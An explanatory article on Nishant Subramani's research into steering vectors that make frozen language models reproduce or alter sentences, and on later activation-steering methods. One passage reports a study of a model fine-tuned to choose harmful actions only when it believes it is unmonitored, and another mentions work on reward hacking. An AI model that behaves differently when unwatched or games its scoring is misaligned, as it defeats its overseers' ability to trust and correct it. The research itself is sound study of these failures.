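# Nishant Subramani on steering language models with latent vectors

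## Nishant Subramani and the question of whether a frozen language model can reproduce any sentence

Nishant Subramani is a natural language processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute. Subramani studies how to control language models through their internal states and how to use those states to judge whether a model's output can be trusted. Subramani and two co-authors wrote *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which introduced the term "steering vector" for a list of numbers that, added to a model's internal state, changes the text the model generates. The idea goes back to a 2019 paper from Subramani's time as a master's student, on the more basic question of whether a trained language model can produce any given sentence without further training.

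According to Subramani's curriculum vitae, Subramani studied for a master's degree at New York University from 2017 to 2019, with Kyunghyun Cho and Sam Bowman as research advisers. After some time in industry, Subramani was a predoctoral researcher under Matthew Peters at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) from June 2021 to October 2023, and began a doctorate under Mona Diab at Carnegie Mellon in August 2023. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, November 2026) still lists Carnegie Mellon as Subramani's affiliation. Subramani also contributed to three large collaborations, which produced the multilingual model BLOOM, the open language model OLMo, and Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens for training language models.

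Subramani (2026) gives the fullest statement of the views behind this work in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, a retrospective on four papers. As models grew, Subramani argues, the field "increasingly treated models as black boxes", with researchers feeding in inputs and scoring outputs but neglecting what happens in between. Subramani thinks this is no longer good enough now that millions of people rely on models that operate external tools and inform high-stakes decisions. People need to be able to control a model's behaviour and know when to trust its output, and Subramani thinks a model's internals can help with both.

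Even if the complaint about testing behaviour is right, studying a model's internals may not work better. Testing behaviour requires no theory of what an internal state means, and it works on models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Whether the internals offer something better is an empirical question, and Subramani's own results are mixed. A 2026 study by Michael Li and Subramani, listed on Subramani's homepage, examined "circuits", small sets of model components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. Li and Subramani found that disabling one task's circuit damaged performance on another task about as much as disabling that other task's own circuit did, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use circuits for targeted repairs. Subramani applies a practical standard, writing on the homepage of "operationalizing" internals. Nikas and colleagues likewise support a growing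 call to judge interpretability research by its usefulness as well as by what it explains.

### What a language model computes

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. To generate text, one picks a token using those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

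Between the incoming token and the prediction lie the hidden states, also known as activations. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes inside one of its layers for each token it processes. In a recurrent network, the dominant design when Subramani started on the problem, the hidden state serves as a running memory, and the network updates it with every token:

h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

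Here x_t is the token at position t, and h_(t-1) and h_t are the states before and after that token. The function f depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Freezing a model means keeping those parameters fixed throughout an experiment. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, changes them by continuing the training on new data. Anything a frozen model generates must therefore come from the abilities it already had and the experimenter's input.

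The experiment also uses BLEU, a score devised for machine translation, to measure how close two texts are. BLEU runs from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning identical, and counts how many sequences of one to four words the texts share. If the target is "the committee will meet again on Tuesday" and the model writes "Thursday" as the last word, six of seven single words match, five of six pairs, four of five triples and three of four quadruples. The geometric mean of those fractions gives a BLEU score of about 81. The same error in the middle of the sentence would lower the score more, because it would break more of the sequences.

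### A decoder for every task

By 2018, researchers were using pretrained language models as general-purpose encoders. They fed a sentence into the model and passed the resulting hidden states to a small classifier. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether a language model could similarly serve as a general-purpose decoder.

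A decoder turns a vector into text. A translation system of that period had an encoder to read a French sentence, for example, and a decoder to write the English one. Developers typically trained the two together on pairs of translated sentences, which are much scarcer than plain text. If one frozen language model could be the decoder for translation, summarisation and other tasks, developers would only have to train an encoder for each task.

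For this to work, every sentence that a task might call for must have some vector that makes the frozen model write it. Without such a vector, even the best encoder can't get the model to produce the sentence. Subramani, Bowman and Cho left out the encoder and studied only whether these vectors exist. Their result is narrower than what the field wanted, as the paper's reviewers recognized. NeurIPS 2019 accepted the paper and published a meta-review alongside it, which acknowledges that the paper does not provide a way to pretrain decoders but says that it "answers a very natural question".

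The intervention amounts to one extra term. With z for the vector, the frozen network computes

h_t = f(h_(t-1) + z, x_t)

The same z is added at every step of the sentence. In the retrospective, Subramani explains that information entering a recurrent network only once degrades as further tokens arrive, and that adding z again at each step slows this degradation. A recurrent model represents a sentence of T tokens as a path through T + 1 states, so the size of that representation depends on the sentence's length. The vector z is the same size for a sentence of five tokens as for one of fifty, and an encoder would need a target of fixed size.

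Finding z for a given sentence is an optimisation problem. One starts from an initial z, computes the log-probability that the model assigns to the sentence, and works out in which direction a small change to z would raise it. Repeating this many times, with the model's parameters untouched, approaches

ẑ = the z that maximises Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t-1), z)

Subramani and his coauthors then reversed the process. They gave the frozen model ẑ and a start-of-sentence marker, and generated the rest of the sentence by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial sentences at each step (here, five) instead of only one. Generation stopped at an end marker or after 100 tokens.

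During the search for z, the model receives the correct preceding tokens at every position, but during decoding it receives only its own earlier output. A single wrong token near the start can therefore cause errors in the rest of the sentence. As a result, a vector can give the target sentence a high probability and still fail to reproduce it.

### How many numbers the vector holds

The models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks that keep two lists of numbers per layer, a hidden state and a cell state. The cell state carries information over longer stretches. In the equations, h stands for both lists across all layers. The largest model had two layers of 1,024 units, so its complete state had 2 states × 2 layers × 1,024 units = 4,096 numbers. Subramani and his co-authors call this total the model dimension. A z of the same size can shift every number in the state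 independently.

They trained three such models, of equal depth but different widths, on 50 million sentences from English Gigaword, a corpus of news articles, with a vocabulary of 20,234 tokens. They then froze the models, drew 100 sentences at random from the development set, which was held out from training, and ran the search from ten initialisations. Using several starting points was sensible because the objective is highly non-convex, with many local peaks where a gradient search can get stuck.

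The small model had 256 units per layer and the medium one had 512, so their model dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. Subramani reports near-perfect recovery for the large model, with at least 99 per cent of the tokens in the decoded text matching the original.

So the answer to the question in the paper's title is "very nearly", at least for the large model and news sentences. The measure counts tokens rather than whole sentences, so fewer than 99 of the 100 sentences may have been reproduced perfectly, but a score of 99 per cent means there were few errors.

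The effect of model size is harder to interpret. Subramani concludes that larger, better trained models allow better recovery. That may well be right, but model quality and the size of z vary together across the three models. The large model is a better model of English than the small one, and its z has four times as many numbers in which to store the sentence. The method allows a z smaller or larger than the model dimension, through a projection that adds no parameters, so an experimenter can vary the size of z while holding the model fixed. In the reviews NeurIPS published, Reviewer 1 mentions an analysis of "effective dimensionality", roughly how many numbers z needs before recovery succeeds.

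Longer sentences were also harder to recover. This could be because z has limited capacity or because errors compound during decoding, and the trend alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Storage or language?

A sceptic could object that four thousand freely adjustable numbers is a lot for one sentence. The search may simply pack the tokens into z, as a compression program would, without using the frozen model's knowledge of English. If so, the near-perfect score would only show that z can store a sentence, and it would offer little hope for a useful decoder.

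Subramani and his co-authors ran two further tests that bear on this. The first used sentences from TED talk transcripts (50, according to the retrospective), which are ordinary English but very different from news prose. The second used gibberish, made by drawing tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary. If z merely stored the sequence, gibberish should be no harder to recover than a TED sentence of the same length.

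Subramani reports that the TED sentences were far easier to recover than random sequences of similar length. This is probably because the frozen model already finds many of the next tokens in real English likely, so z only has to change the predictions where the model would have chosen a different token. In a random sequence, z has to override the model's predictions at every token.

However, Subramani reports that even the gibberish in the control was recovered almost perfectly up to a length of 28 tokens. That takes up little of the vector's nominal capacity. Picking one token out of 20,234 takes about 14.3 bits, so 28 random tokens take roughly 400 bits, and 4,096 numbers could hold ten times that even at one bit each. The limit at 28 tokens therefore probably comes from the search's ability to find a good z, or the frozen network's ability to decode it, rather than from raw capacity.

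This limits what the headline result can prove. Recovering a fifteen-token news sentence exactly is weak evidence that z draws on the model's knowledge of English, because fifteen tokens of nonsense would have been recovered too. The evidence that z does more than store tokens comes from longer sequences, where English is recovered better than nonsense. Even that shows only that the model helps with the decoding, not that the vectors are arranged in a useful way, such as with similar sentences close together. Without a useful arrangement, it would be very hard for an encoder to map sentences to vectors. Subramani acknowledges in the retrospective that the 2019 results do not guarantee that the space of vectors is good for anything beyond reproducing one sentence at a time.

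### The cost of finding a vector

The method as it stood could not write anything new by itself, because finding z required already having the sentence. It would have become useful only with an encoder that could predict z from a task's input, and the obvious way to train one would have required vectors for many sentences.

Finding those vectors took a lot of computation. Subramani and his coauthors used nonlinear conjugate gradient, a classical method that chooses each new direction using the previous ones, then searches along it for a good step length. A single update can take several passes through the model. Subramani says the method was very slow and couldn't easily be sped up on graphics processors at the time, which held back adoption. Meanwhile, the general-purpose decoder came about in another way, as models became good enough for users to describe the task in plain words in the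 prompt.

Subramani and his co-authors had trained the language models with Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, at a learning rate of 0.0001. For the search they used conjugate gradient instead, because the objective is so strongly non-convex. When Subramani later turned to the transformer model GPT-2, Adam with a learning rate of 1.0 was enough to find the vectors. A rate that suits millions of parameters over a long training run may be far too small for a single vector, because Adam changes each number by roughly the learning rate at each step. At 0.0001, an entry of z would need about 10,000 steps to move by 1.

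## Extracting a steering vector for a sentence from frozen GPT-2

In *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani and Suresh (2020) repeated the recovery experiment with GPT-2, an OpenAI transformer, in place of the LSTM. Their goal was still a general-purpose decoder for tasks such as translation.

Because a transformer has no running memory, an experimenter has to choose where in GPT-2 to add the steering vector, and at which positions, or timesteps. GPT-2 first looks up an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, for each token. The embeddings then pass through twelve layers. Each layer has a self-attention part, which lets a position draw on the hidden states of earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output head turns the hidden state into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens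 in the vocabulary.

Subramani and Suresh compared several places to add the steering vector, using 64 sentences with four random starts each. Adding the same vector at the embedding and in every layer gave an average BLEU of 98.8, compared with 44.6 at the embedding alone and 3.3 just before the output head. The vector had 768 numbers, less than a fifth of the 4,096 in the large LSTM's vector, and Adam found it within 1,000 steps. Splitting it into two or four shorter vectors lowered BLEU to 83.0 at best.

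### The 2022 algorithm

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, kept GPT-2 and showed that one vector in one layer is enough. The objective is the one from 2019: find the vector, here called z_steer, that gives the target sentence the highest log-probability. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw random starting values for z_steer.
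2. Run the frozen model over the target sentence, adding z_steer to the hidden states at the chosen layer and timesteps.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss L, which is low when the model gives each correct next token a high probability.
4. Work out how L changes with each number in z_steer, and move z_steer a step in the direction that lowers L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to 500 times.

The paper's pseudocode has a sign error at step 4, where it adds the gradient of the loss to the vector. This increases the loss, making the sentence less likely with each step. The update should be z_steer ← z_steer − η ∂L/∂z_steer, where η is the learning rate. The error is almost certainly only in the paper and not in the code used for the experiments, because increasing the loss could not have produced the results below. The pseudocode also shows a plain gradient step, whereas the experiments used Adam.

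To recover the sentence, the frozen model takes a start marker and the vector, then generates the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) until it produces an end marker or reaches 1,024 tokens. In the retrospective, Subramani counts a vector as a steering vector for a sentence only if greedy decoding reproduces it exactly.

The 256 test sentences came from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. Subramani and colleagues sorted the sentences in each corpus into eight groups by length, from 5–10 words up to 40–128, and drew eight sentences from each group.

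### Where the vector has to go

The table gives the BLEU scores for a selection of injection locations. The paper numbers GPT-2's layers from 0 to 11.

| Injection location | Every timestep | First timestep only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 33.99 | – |
| Layer 0, after self-attention | 33.25 | – |
| Layer 0, after feed-forward | 97.68 | – |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | 100 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after feed-forward | 100 | 99.25 |
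| Layer 10, after feed-forward | 95.24 | – |
| Layer 11, after self-attention | 86.04 | – |
| Layer 11, after feed-forward | 6.29 | – |
| Just before the output head | 6.72 | – |
| All layers, both parts | 100 | 91.72 |

The appendix results show that a steering vector works almost anywhere in the network except at the two ends. Of the 24 places inside the layers, 21 give a BLEU of at least 95, and the middle is slightly better than the rest. Subramani and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the middle, and suggest that its hidden states are rich enough for a small change to determine a whole sentence.

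The failure at the output end follows from simple algebra. Write h_t for the final hidden state at position t and W for the matrix that turns it into scores. With the vector added just before the head, the scores are

W(h_t + z) = W h_t + W z

The term W z is the same at every position. It can make "dog" and "cat" more likely throughout, but it can't help the model choose "dog" after the first "the" and "cat" after the second in "the dog chased the cat". Word order has to come from W h_t, which the frozen model computes from the preceding tokens alone. A vector added at an earlier layer doesn't have this limit because later layers can combine it with the position and the preceding words.

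Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found the same limit in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained a single vector in the last layer of a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to improve its answers. The vector mostly made the model more likely to begin with "To", and appending "To" to each prompt gave about three quarters of the gain.

The failure at the input end is harder to explain. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the embedding captures only low-level information. That can't fully explain the failure, because adding the same vector at both the embedding and the output head scores 83.27, although adding it at either place alone fails. In the 2020 experiments, the average of 44.6 at the embedding rose to 71.9 when Subramani and Suresh counted only the best of the four starts for each sentence. So for many sentences a good vector exists at the embedding, but the search often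 misses it.

A vector injected only at the first timestep can determine a sentence of up to 128 words, whereas the LSTM needed the vector at every step. In a transformer, the first position's hidden state doesn't fade as the text grows, because every later position can access it directly through self-attention in the layers above the injection.

### Robustness and size

To test whether the search depends on its starting point, Subramani and colleagues ran it from eight random starts for each of the 64 book sentences. For 63 of them, all eight vectors recovered the sentence perfectly. The vectors for one sentence also lay much closer to each other than to those for other sentences. Averaging a sentence's eight vectors gave a vector that still scored 99.4, even though the average of good solutions need not be a solution itself.

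To find out how many numbers the vector needs, they searched for shorter vectors and expanded them to 768 numbers with a fixed random matrix. Vectors of 192, 384, 576 and 768 numbers scored 43.43, 83.29, 93.93 and 100. All four sizes could recover short sentences, and the shorter vectors did worse mainly on long ones.

The paper therefore suggests that a vector can take less space than its sentence. At seven characters per word, 128 words take 896 bytes as text. A full vector takes 1,536 bytes at half precision (16 bits per number), but one of 384 numbers takes 768 bytes. Subramani and colleagues say the smaller vector loses a little recovery, which understates a fall from 100 to 83.29. The loss is presumably larger at 128 words, because that score is an average over a test set in which seven of the eight groups contain sentences of 40 words or fewer. Yet the smaller vector saves space only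 for sentences of more than about 110 words. Listing the token numbers at two bytes each would store 128 tokens in 256 bytes and lose nothing.

### Is the vector just storage?

At half precision, a vector of 768 numbers holds 12,288 bits. Picking one token out of 50,257 takes about 15.6 bits, so 128 arbitrary tokens need about 2,000 bits. The vector can hold about six times that, and even the 192-number version holds 3,072 bits. Capacity therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the search just memorizes the sentence in the vector. The poor score at 192 numbers shows only that the search and the frozen model can't use all of the nominal capacity.

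The argument against rote storage rests on two control sets. Subramani and colleagues made one by shuffling the tokens within each book sentence. The other was the random-token test from 2019, with lengths matched to the book sentences. When they injected the vector at layer 6, they recovered real sentences best, shuffled sentences less well and random tokens worst. The relative gap between random tokens and the rest was larger when they added the vector only at the first timestep, which they take as a sign that this setting may reduce unwanted memorisation.

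As with the LSTM, the gap between real and random text shows that the frozen model helps with decoding, but not that the vector holds anything more abstract than tokens. In the 2020 experiments, Subramani and Suresh found that the error was about five times as high on random tokens as on real text. The error on real text was only 1.6 points, so random tokens must still have scored around 92, which means a vector can evidently hold a lot of random text.

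Subramani and colleagues also conclude from the gap between real and shuffled sentences that the vectors encode some information about word order. The gap fits at least as well with GPT-2 itself supplying most of the word order in real sentences. Because GPT-2 already predicts normal English word order, the vector needs to say little about it for a real sentence, but has to specify the order of a shuffled sentence almost entirely by itself, which is harder.

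### One vector in larger models

Later researchers have mostly put the vector in front of the text, as an artificial token that the real tokens can attend to. The 2022 paper also tried this on the book sentences. One prepended vector scored 81.7, five scored 94.3 and ten scored 98.7, with no further gain at twenty or fifty. Subramani and colleagues call this much lower than recovery with an injected vector, which is fair for one prepended vector but overstates the gap for ten.

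Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, under certain conditions, changing the hidden state of one existing token gives an attention head exactly the output it would have had with an extra prompt token. The proof covers a single layer with the other hidden states held fixed, so it doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent for a whole model. Still, adding a vector at the first timestep in layer 6 is rather like adding a prompt token halfway through the network. That location may explain the steering vector's advantage in GPT-2.

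Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, confirmed that one prepended vector often fails to make GPT-2 reproduce a passage. GPT-2 reproduced 11 of 20 passages of about 23 tokens and none of 20 at about 213 tokens, even with up to 3,000 search steps. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all of them with the same method.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text a single vector can hold. In Llama-3.1-8B, one prepended vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens of book text, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. In Pythia-160M, which is about GPT-2's size, the limits were 80 and 65 tokens.

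They also found a better way to ask the storage question. Instead of counting tokens, one can count how many bits of the model's uncertainty about the text the vector removes:

information gain = H(text under the model alone) − H(text under the model with the vector)

Here H is the total cross-entropy in bits, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain averaged 4,866 bits on books and 4,541 on random words. The vector held about twice as many tokens of English as of random words, but nearly the same amount of information. The natural interpretation is that the vector supplies what the model could not have predicted, up to a roughly fixed limit, and the model's knowledge of English supplies the rest. This would explain the ranking in the 2022 controls even if the vector does not represent meaning. The two gains are less similar in small models. For Pythia-160M,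 the gain was 396 bits on books and 501 on random words, both less than 5% of the 12,288 bits that the vector's 768 numbers could nominally hold.

The figure of 1,568 tokens needs correcting because Kuratov and colleagues required 99 per cent of tokens to be right only when the model received the correct preceding tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and then let the model generate freely. At 1,568 tokens, average accuracy fell from 99.96 per cent to 40.44 per cent. The spread was so wide that nearly every text must have been reproduced either in full or hardly at all. A mistake in the first token or two usually caused the failures.

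Tarasov and colleagues instead lengthened the target one token at a time and stopped when they could no longer get every token right. By that stricter standard, which is close to the one Subramani and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1,438 tokens. Restricting the search to 256 dimensions made it easier and raised the average to 1,697, so the earlier limit was partly due to the search.

They also cut models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly and measured again. Qwen3-8B could recover 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. This fits the pattern in GPT-2, which could recover most sentences with one layer left but almost none with every layer removed.

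A vector's ability to recover a text perfectly is a poor guide to its usefulness. Tarasov and colleagues put a vector that encoded a passage in front of the passage and gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about how the passage continued. The vector added no false information, yet accuracy fell from 61.91 to 40.80 per cent. On a test that required the model to generate its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. Without fine-tuning the model they used, Sastre and Rosá could not get it to do anything with a stored text except repeat it.

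Later results give less reason than the averaging test in GPT-2 to think that the vectors are arranged in a way an encoder could learn. Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors for the same text can be far apart and nearly at right angles, even when the searches for them start from the same point. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, used two learned vectors to make a frozen model produce hundreds of tokens in a single pass. Points on the straight line between two solutions for the same text failed to reproduce it, but points on a slightly curved path between them did reproduce it.

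Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, tried to add structure to the vectors in this two-vector method. Recovery got worse when they pushed one of the vectors towards a sentence embedding, a vector from another model that represents the text's meaning. It did not get worse when they only required the vectors for different texts to be about as similar to each other as the texts' sentence embeddings were.

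## Steering towards a concept, and the later methods of activation steering

A vector that makes GPT-2 repeat an existing sentence has little practical use. It would be more useful if changing the vector changed the sentence predictably. In their 2022 paper, Subramani and colleagues tested this by using only arithmetic on steering vectors to try to turn negative Yelp reviews positive and positive ones negative.

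They extracted vectors for 100 sentences of each kind, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is an offset vector, which points from typical negative sentences towards typical positive ones. To change a new sentence, they first extracted its own vector and then added a multiple of the offset:

z_new = z_sentence + λ(z̄_positive − z̄_negative)

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength, and λ = 1 moves the vector by the full difference between the two averages. To make a sentence negative, they reversed the offset. They then injected the new vector in layer 7 at the first timestep, and GPT-2 decoded it.

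GPT-2 still wrote the negative sentence "the desserts were very bland" at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, but changed it to "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5 and 2. The positive sentence "the taste is excellent!" also stayed the same up to λ = 1. It became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter" at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

Subramani and colleagues print ten such examples, and in seven of them the sentence is still unchanged at λ = 1. This is probably because greedy decoding gives the same text throughout a region around each sentence's vector, which they also noticed when moving in small steps from one sentence's vector to another's. The text changes only once the offset carries the vector out of that region, and the λ needed varies by sentence. "Fries are n't worth coming back" became "fries are good" at 0.5, while "i highly recommend this place!" didn't change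 until 2, when it became "i was very disappointed". If λ is too large, the sentence stops expressing an opinion, as when one praising fresh food became "the food was produced in the past" at 2.5.

In the retrospective, Subramani says that a single direction can flip sentiment "reliably". Even if the same direction works for every sentence, anyone using the method would have to search for the right strength, which varies between sentences.

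Subramani and colleagues scored the test set with a classifier fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, to check whether the sentiment had flipped, and with BLEU against the original sentence, to measure how much of the wording was kept. Copying the input gives a perfect BLEU score but no flips, so they plotted the two measures against each other for ten values of λ from 0.25 to 10. Neither measure tests fluency directly, and the classifier would probably count the "bitter taste" sentence as a success.

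On these measures the method did about as well as several autoencoders (models trained to compress a sentence into a vector and rebuild it), including a 2017 system built for sentiment transfer. The steering method needed only 100 labelled sentences per class and remained competitive when given only ten. Systems that borrow techniques from unsupervised machine translation did much better, but they learned from the full training set and used a different test set, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

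### Style edits, similarity and sampling

Subramani and colleagues also tried the method on 19 tasks from StylePTB, a benchmark of small edits such as turning an active sentence passive. It scored well on some, such as emphasising an adjective, where it got a BLEU-1 of 0.774, against 0.676 for the best specialised system and 0.263 for a fine-tuned GPT-2. But it seems likely that many outputs were identical or nearly identical to the input. The experiment used λ = 0.25, and in the sentiment examples most sentences had not changed at twice that strength. BLEU-1 counts matching single words and ignores their order, so a nearly unchanged sentence can still score well.

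A copy of the input can score well on such a test. If the input is "the dog chased the cat" and the right answer is "the cat was chased by the dog", every word of the input appears in the answer, so BLEU-1 only penalises the copy for being two words short and gives it about 0.67. The method's actual score for active to passive was 0.666. One invented example can't show that the method was copying, but its results on other tasks fit that explanation. Moving a phrase from the front of a sentence to the back leaves the words the same, so a copy should score close to 1, and the method scored 0.819. Its worst score, 0.120, was on a task that deletes a whole statement from the sentence, where a copy contains many words that aren't in the answer. The best specialised system scored 0.706 on that task. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that returns its input unchanged, which would have settled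 whether copying explains the scores.

The sentence-similarity test is better evidence that the vectors capture something about meaning. It used STS-B, a benchmark in which people rated how similar two sentences are. Subramani and colleagues compared these ratings with the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' steering vectors. The Spearman rank correlation, multiplied by 100, was 52.08. Averaging the hidden states of BERT, another pretrained model, gave 47.29, and averaging GPT-2's gave 25.92. Searching for steering vectors therefore extracted considerably more about meaning from GPT-2 than averaging did. A version of BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs reached 77.03.

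Sampling new vectors mostly failed. Subramani and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each of the 768 numbers across the vectors of 4,000 Yelp sentences, then drew 24 new vectors and decoded them. Five gave full sentences, and the rest gave single words or fragments, such as "nomnomnom". None of the five reads like a Yelp review, and one is a news report about refugees. The whole problem may be that each number was drawn independently, which ignores how the numbers vary together. Still, matching the average and spread of each number was usually not enough to produce useful text.

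### From sentence vectors to activations

The 2022 method needs a gradient search for every sentence, including each new one that somebody wants to change. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, did away with the search. Their method, Activation Addition, starts from two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They run the frozen model on each, record the hidden states entering a chosen layer and subtract one set from the other. They then multiply the difference by a strength c and add it to the hidden states of the user's prompt at the same layer:

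h_new = h + c(h_love − h_hate)

The model then continues as usual. When a "weddings" vector was added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, over 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without it. Turner and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the expectation that the middle layers work best, but the effect in their own wedding test peaked at layer 6 of 48.

Like Subramani's method, Activation Addition adds a vector to a frozen model, but it doesn't steer the model to an exact sentence. The wedding vector, for example, changes the topic without fixing any particular words. Activation Addition can also make the text somewhat less fluent. When Turner and colleagues steered the model OPT away from toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

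A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averages the difference in activations over many pairs, so incidental differences tend to cancel out. Representation engineering, a broader programme that Zou and colleagues set out in 2023, uses patterns across many examples to monitor and change concepts in a model.

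Researchers often call a vector of this averaged kind a "difference of means", or DiffMean. Subramani uses the same name in the retrospective for the 2022 method, but the two calculations differ:

- 2022: average of ẑ(x) over positive sentences − average of ẑ(x) over negative ones
- later: average of h(x) over positive examples − average of h(x) over negative ones

Here ẑ(x) is the steering vector for x, and h(x) is the hidden state the model computes when it reads x. Finding ẑ(x) takes a gradient search, while computing h(x) takes one pass through the model. But the search selects ẑ(x) for its effect on the output, and h(x) may include a lot that doesn't affect what the model writes next.

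The retrospective also makes the 2022 experiment look more like current practice than it was. It describes steering towards positive sentiment as adding λ(z̄_positive − z̄_negative) to the model. The experiment always added this offset to a vector that already reproduced the sentence, so the results don't show whether the offset alone would have made GPT-2 more positive on an ordinary prompt. Subramani does acknowledge that later concept steering uses activations rather than a space of optimised vectors.

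Researchers have since returned to gradient search for cases where they can't assemble many contrasting examples. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimise a vector on a single prompt to make a chosen response more likely, to make one less likely, or to raise the likelihood of one response while lowering that of another. In a companion post, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, Dunefsky credits the 2022 paper with earlier work on making a chosen response more likely. Subramani and colleagues wanted their vector to reproduce its target, whereas Dunefsky and Cohan want theirs to change behaviour on prompts not used in the search.

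In one test, Dunefsky and Cohan used a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose harmful actions only when a prompt suggested that nobody was monitoring it. They optimised each vector on a single prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector produced harmful choices on 93.4 per cent of such prompts, and subtracting it produced harmless choices on 83.4 per cent of the prompts where the model normally behaved badly. The model's creators had tried contrastive averaging on the prompts where the model behaved well, and got harmful choices whether they added or subtracted the vector. Dunefsky and Cohan's results varied a lot with the training prompt, so the best vector's results overstate what a user could expect from an arbitrary one.

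The search can also use more than one example. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes optimising one vector over 108 examples to discourage a model from exploiting flaws in how a task scores its work.

### The claims to priority

In the retrospective, Subramani makes two claims about the 2022 paper. The first is that it coined the term "steering vector". This looks right for language models, though engineers had long used the phrase for something unrelated in antenna arrays. Turner and colleagues cite the paper for the term. Subramani notes that people now commonly use it for vectors that steer towards a concept. The "weddings" vector, for example, would fail the original requirement of exact steering.

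The second claim is much stronger: "For the first time, we show that concept steering at inference-time is possible." Inference time means while the model is running, with no further training. At least two earlier results seem to contradict the claim.

In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network on Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked sentiment. They could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit's value during generation. In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues introduced Plug and Play Language Models, which steered a frozen GPT-2 towards a topic or sentiment. A separate classifier scores the text for the wanted attribute, and the method uses the classifier's gradients to change the model's activations as it generates. Turner and colleagues call this method "an early antecedent" of activation engineering.

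Subramani could reply that these were different methods. The sentiment neuron was one unit that happened to exist in a network trained on reviews, and another concept may not have one. Plug and Play needs a classifier for each attribute and has to compute new gradients during generation. The 2022 offset needs only labelled sentences, and once computed it stays the same for every input. Researchers had already added offset vectors to change style in text autoencoders, but those models had to learn a suitable space first.

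These differences support the claim that the 2022 method was new, but not that it was the first to steer towards a concept at inference time. Plug and Play was closer to current practice in one respect, because it steered open-ended text, whereas the 2022 experiment edited sentences whose vectors were already known. Subramani and colleagues cited Plug and Play in 2022 among the successes that led them to work on hidden states. They can probably claim to have been the first to change sentiment in a frozen, general-purpose transformer with a fixed offset between averaged vectors.

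### How reliably steering works

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what they intended. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. This makes sense, because an average of differences that point in many directions may represent none of them well. Users can check how closely the differences align before they rely on a vector.

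The repetition that Subramani and colleagues saw at high λ has also appeared in larger tests. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) used steering to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Steering worked, but high strengths consistently made the text degenerate into repetition.

Whether steering is worth these drawbacks depends on the alternatives, and the obvious one is prompting, or asking the model for what you want. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, using up to 500 concepts. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than their best prompting method without causing more side effects overall. The table shows some of their results for the smaller model on English prompts. Each column shows a change on a scale from 0 to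 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of mean activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Single optimised vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Learned direction with variable strength | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

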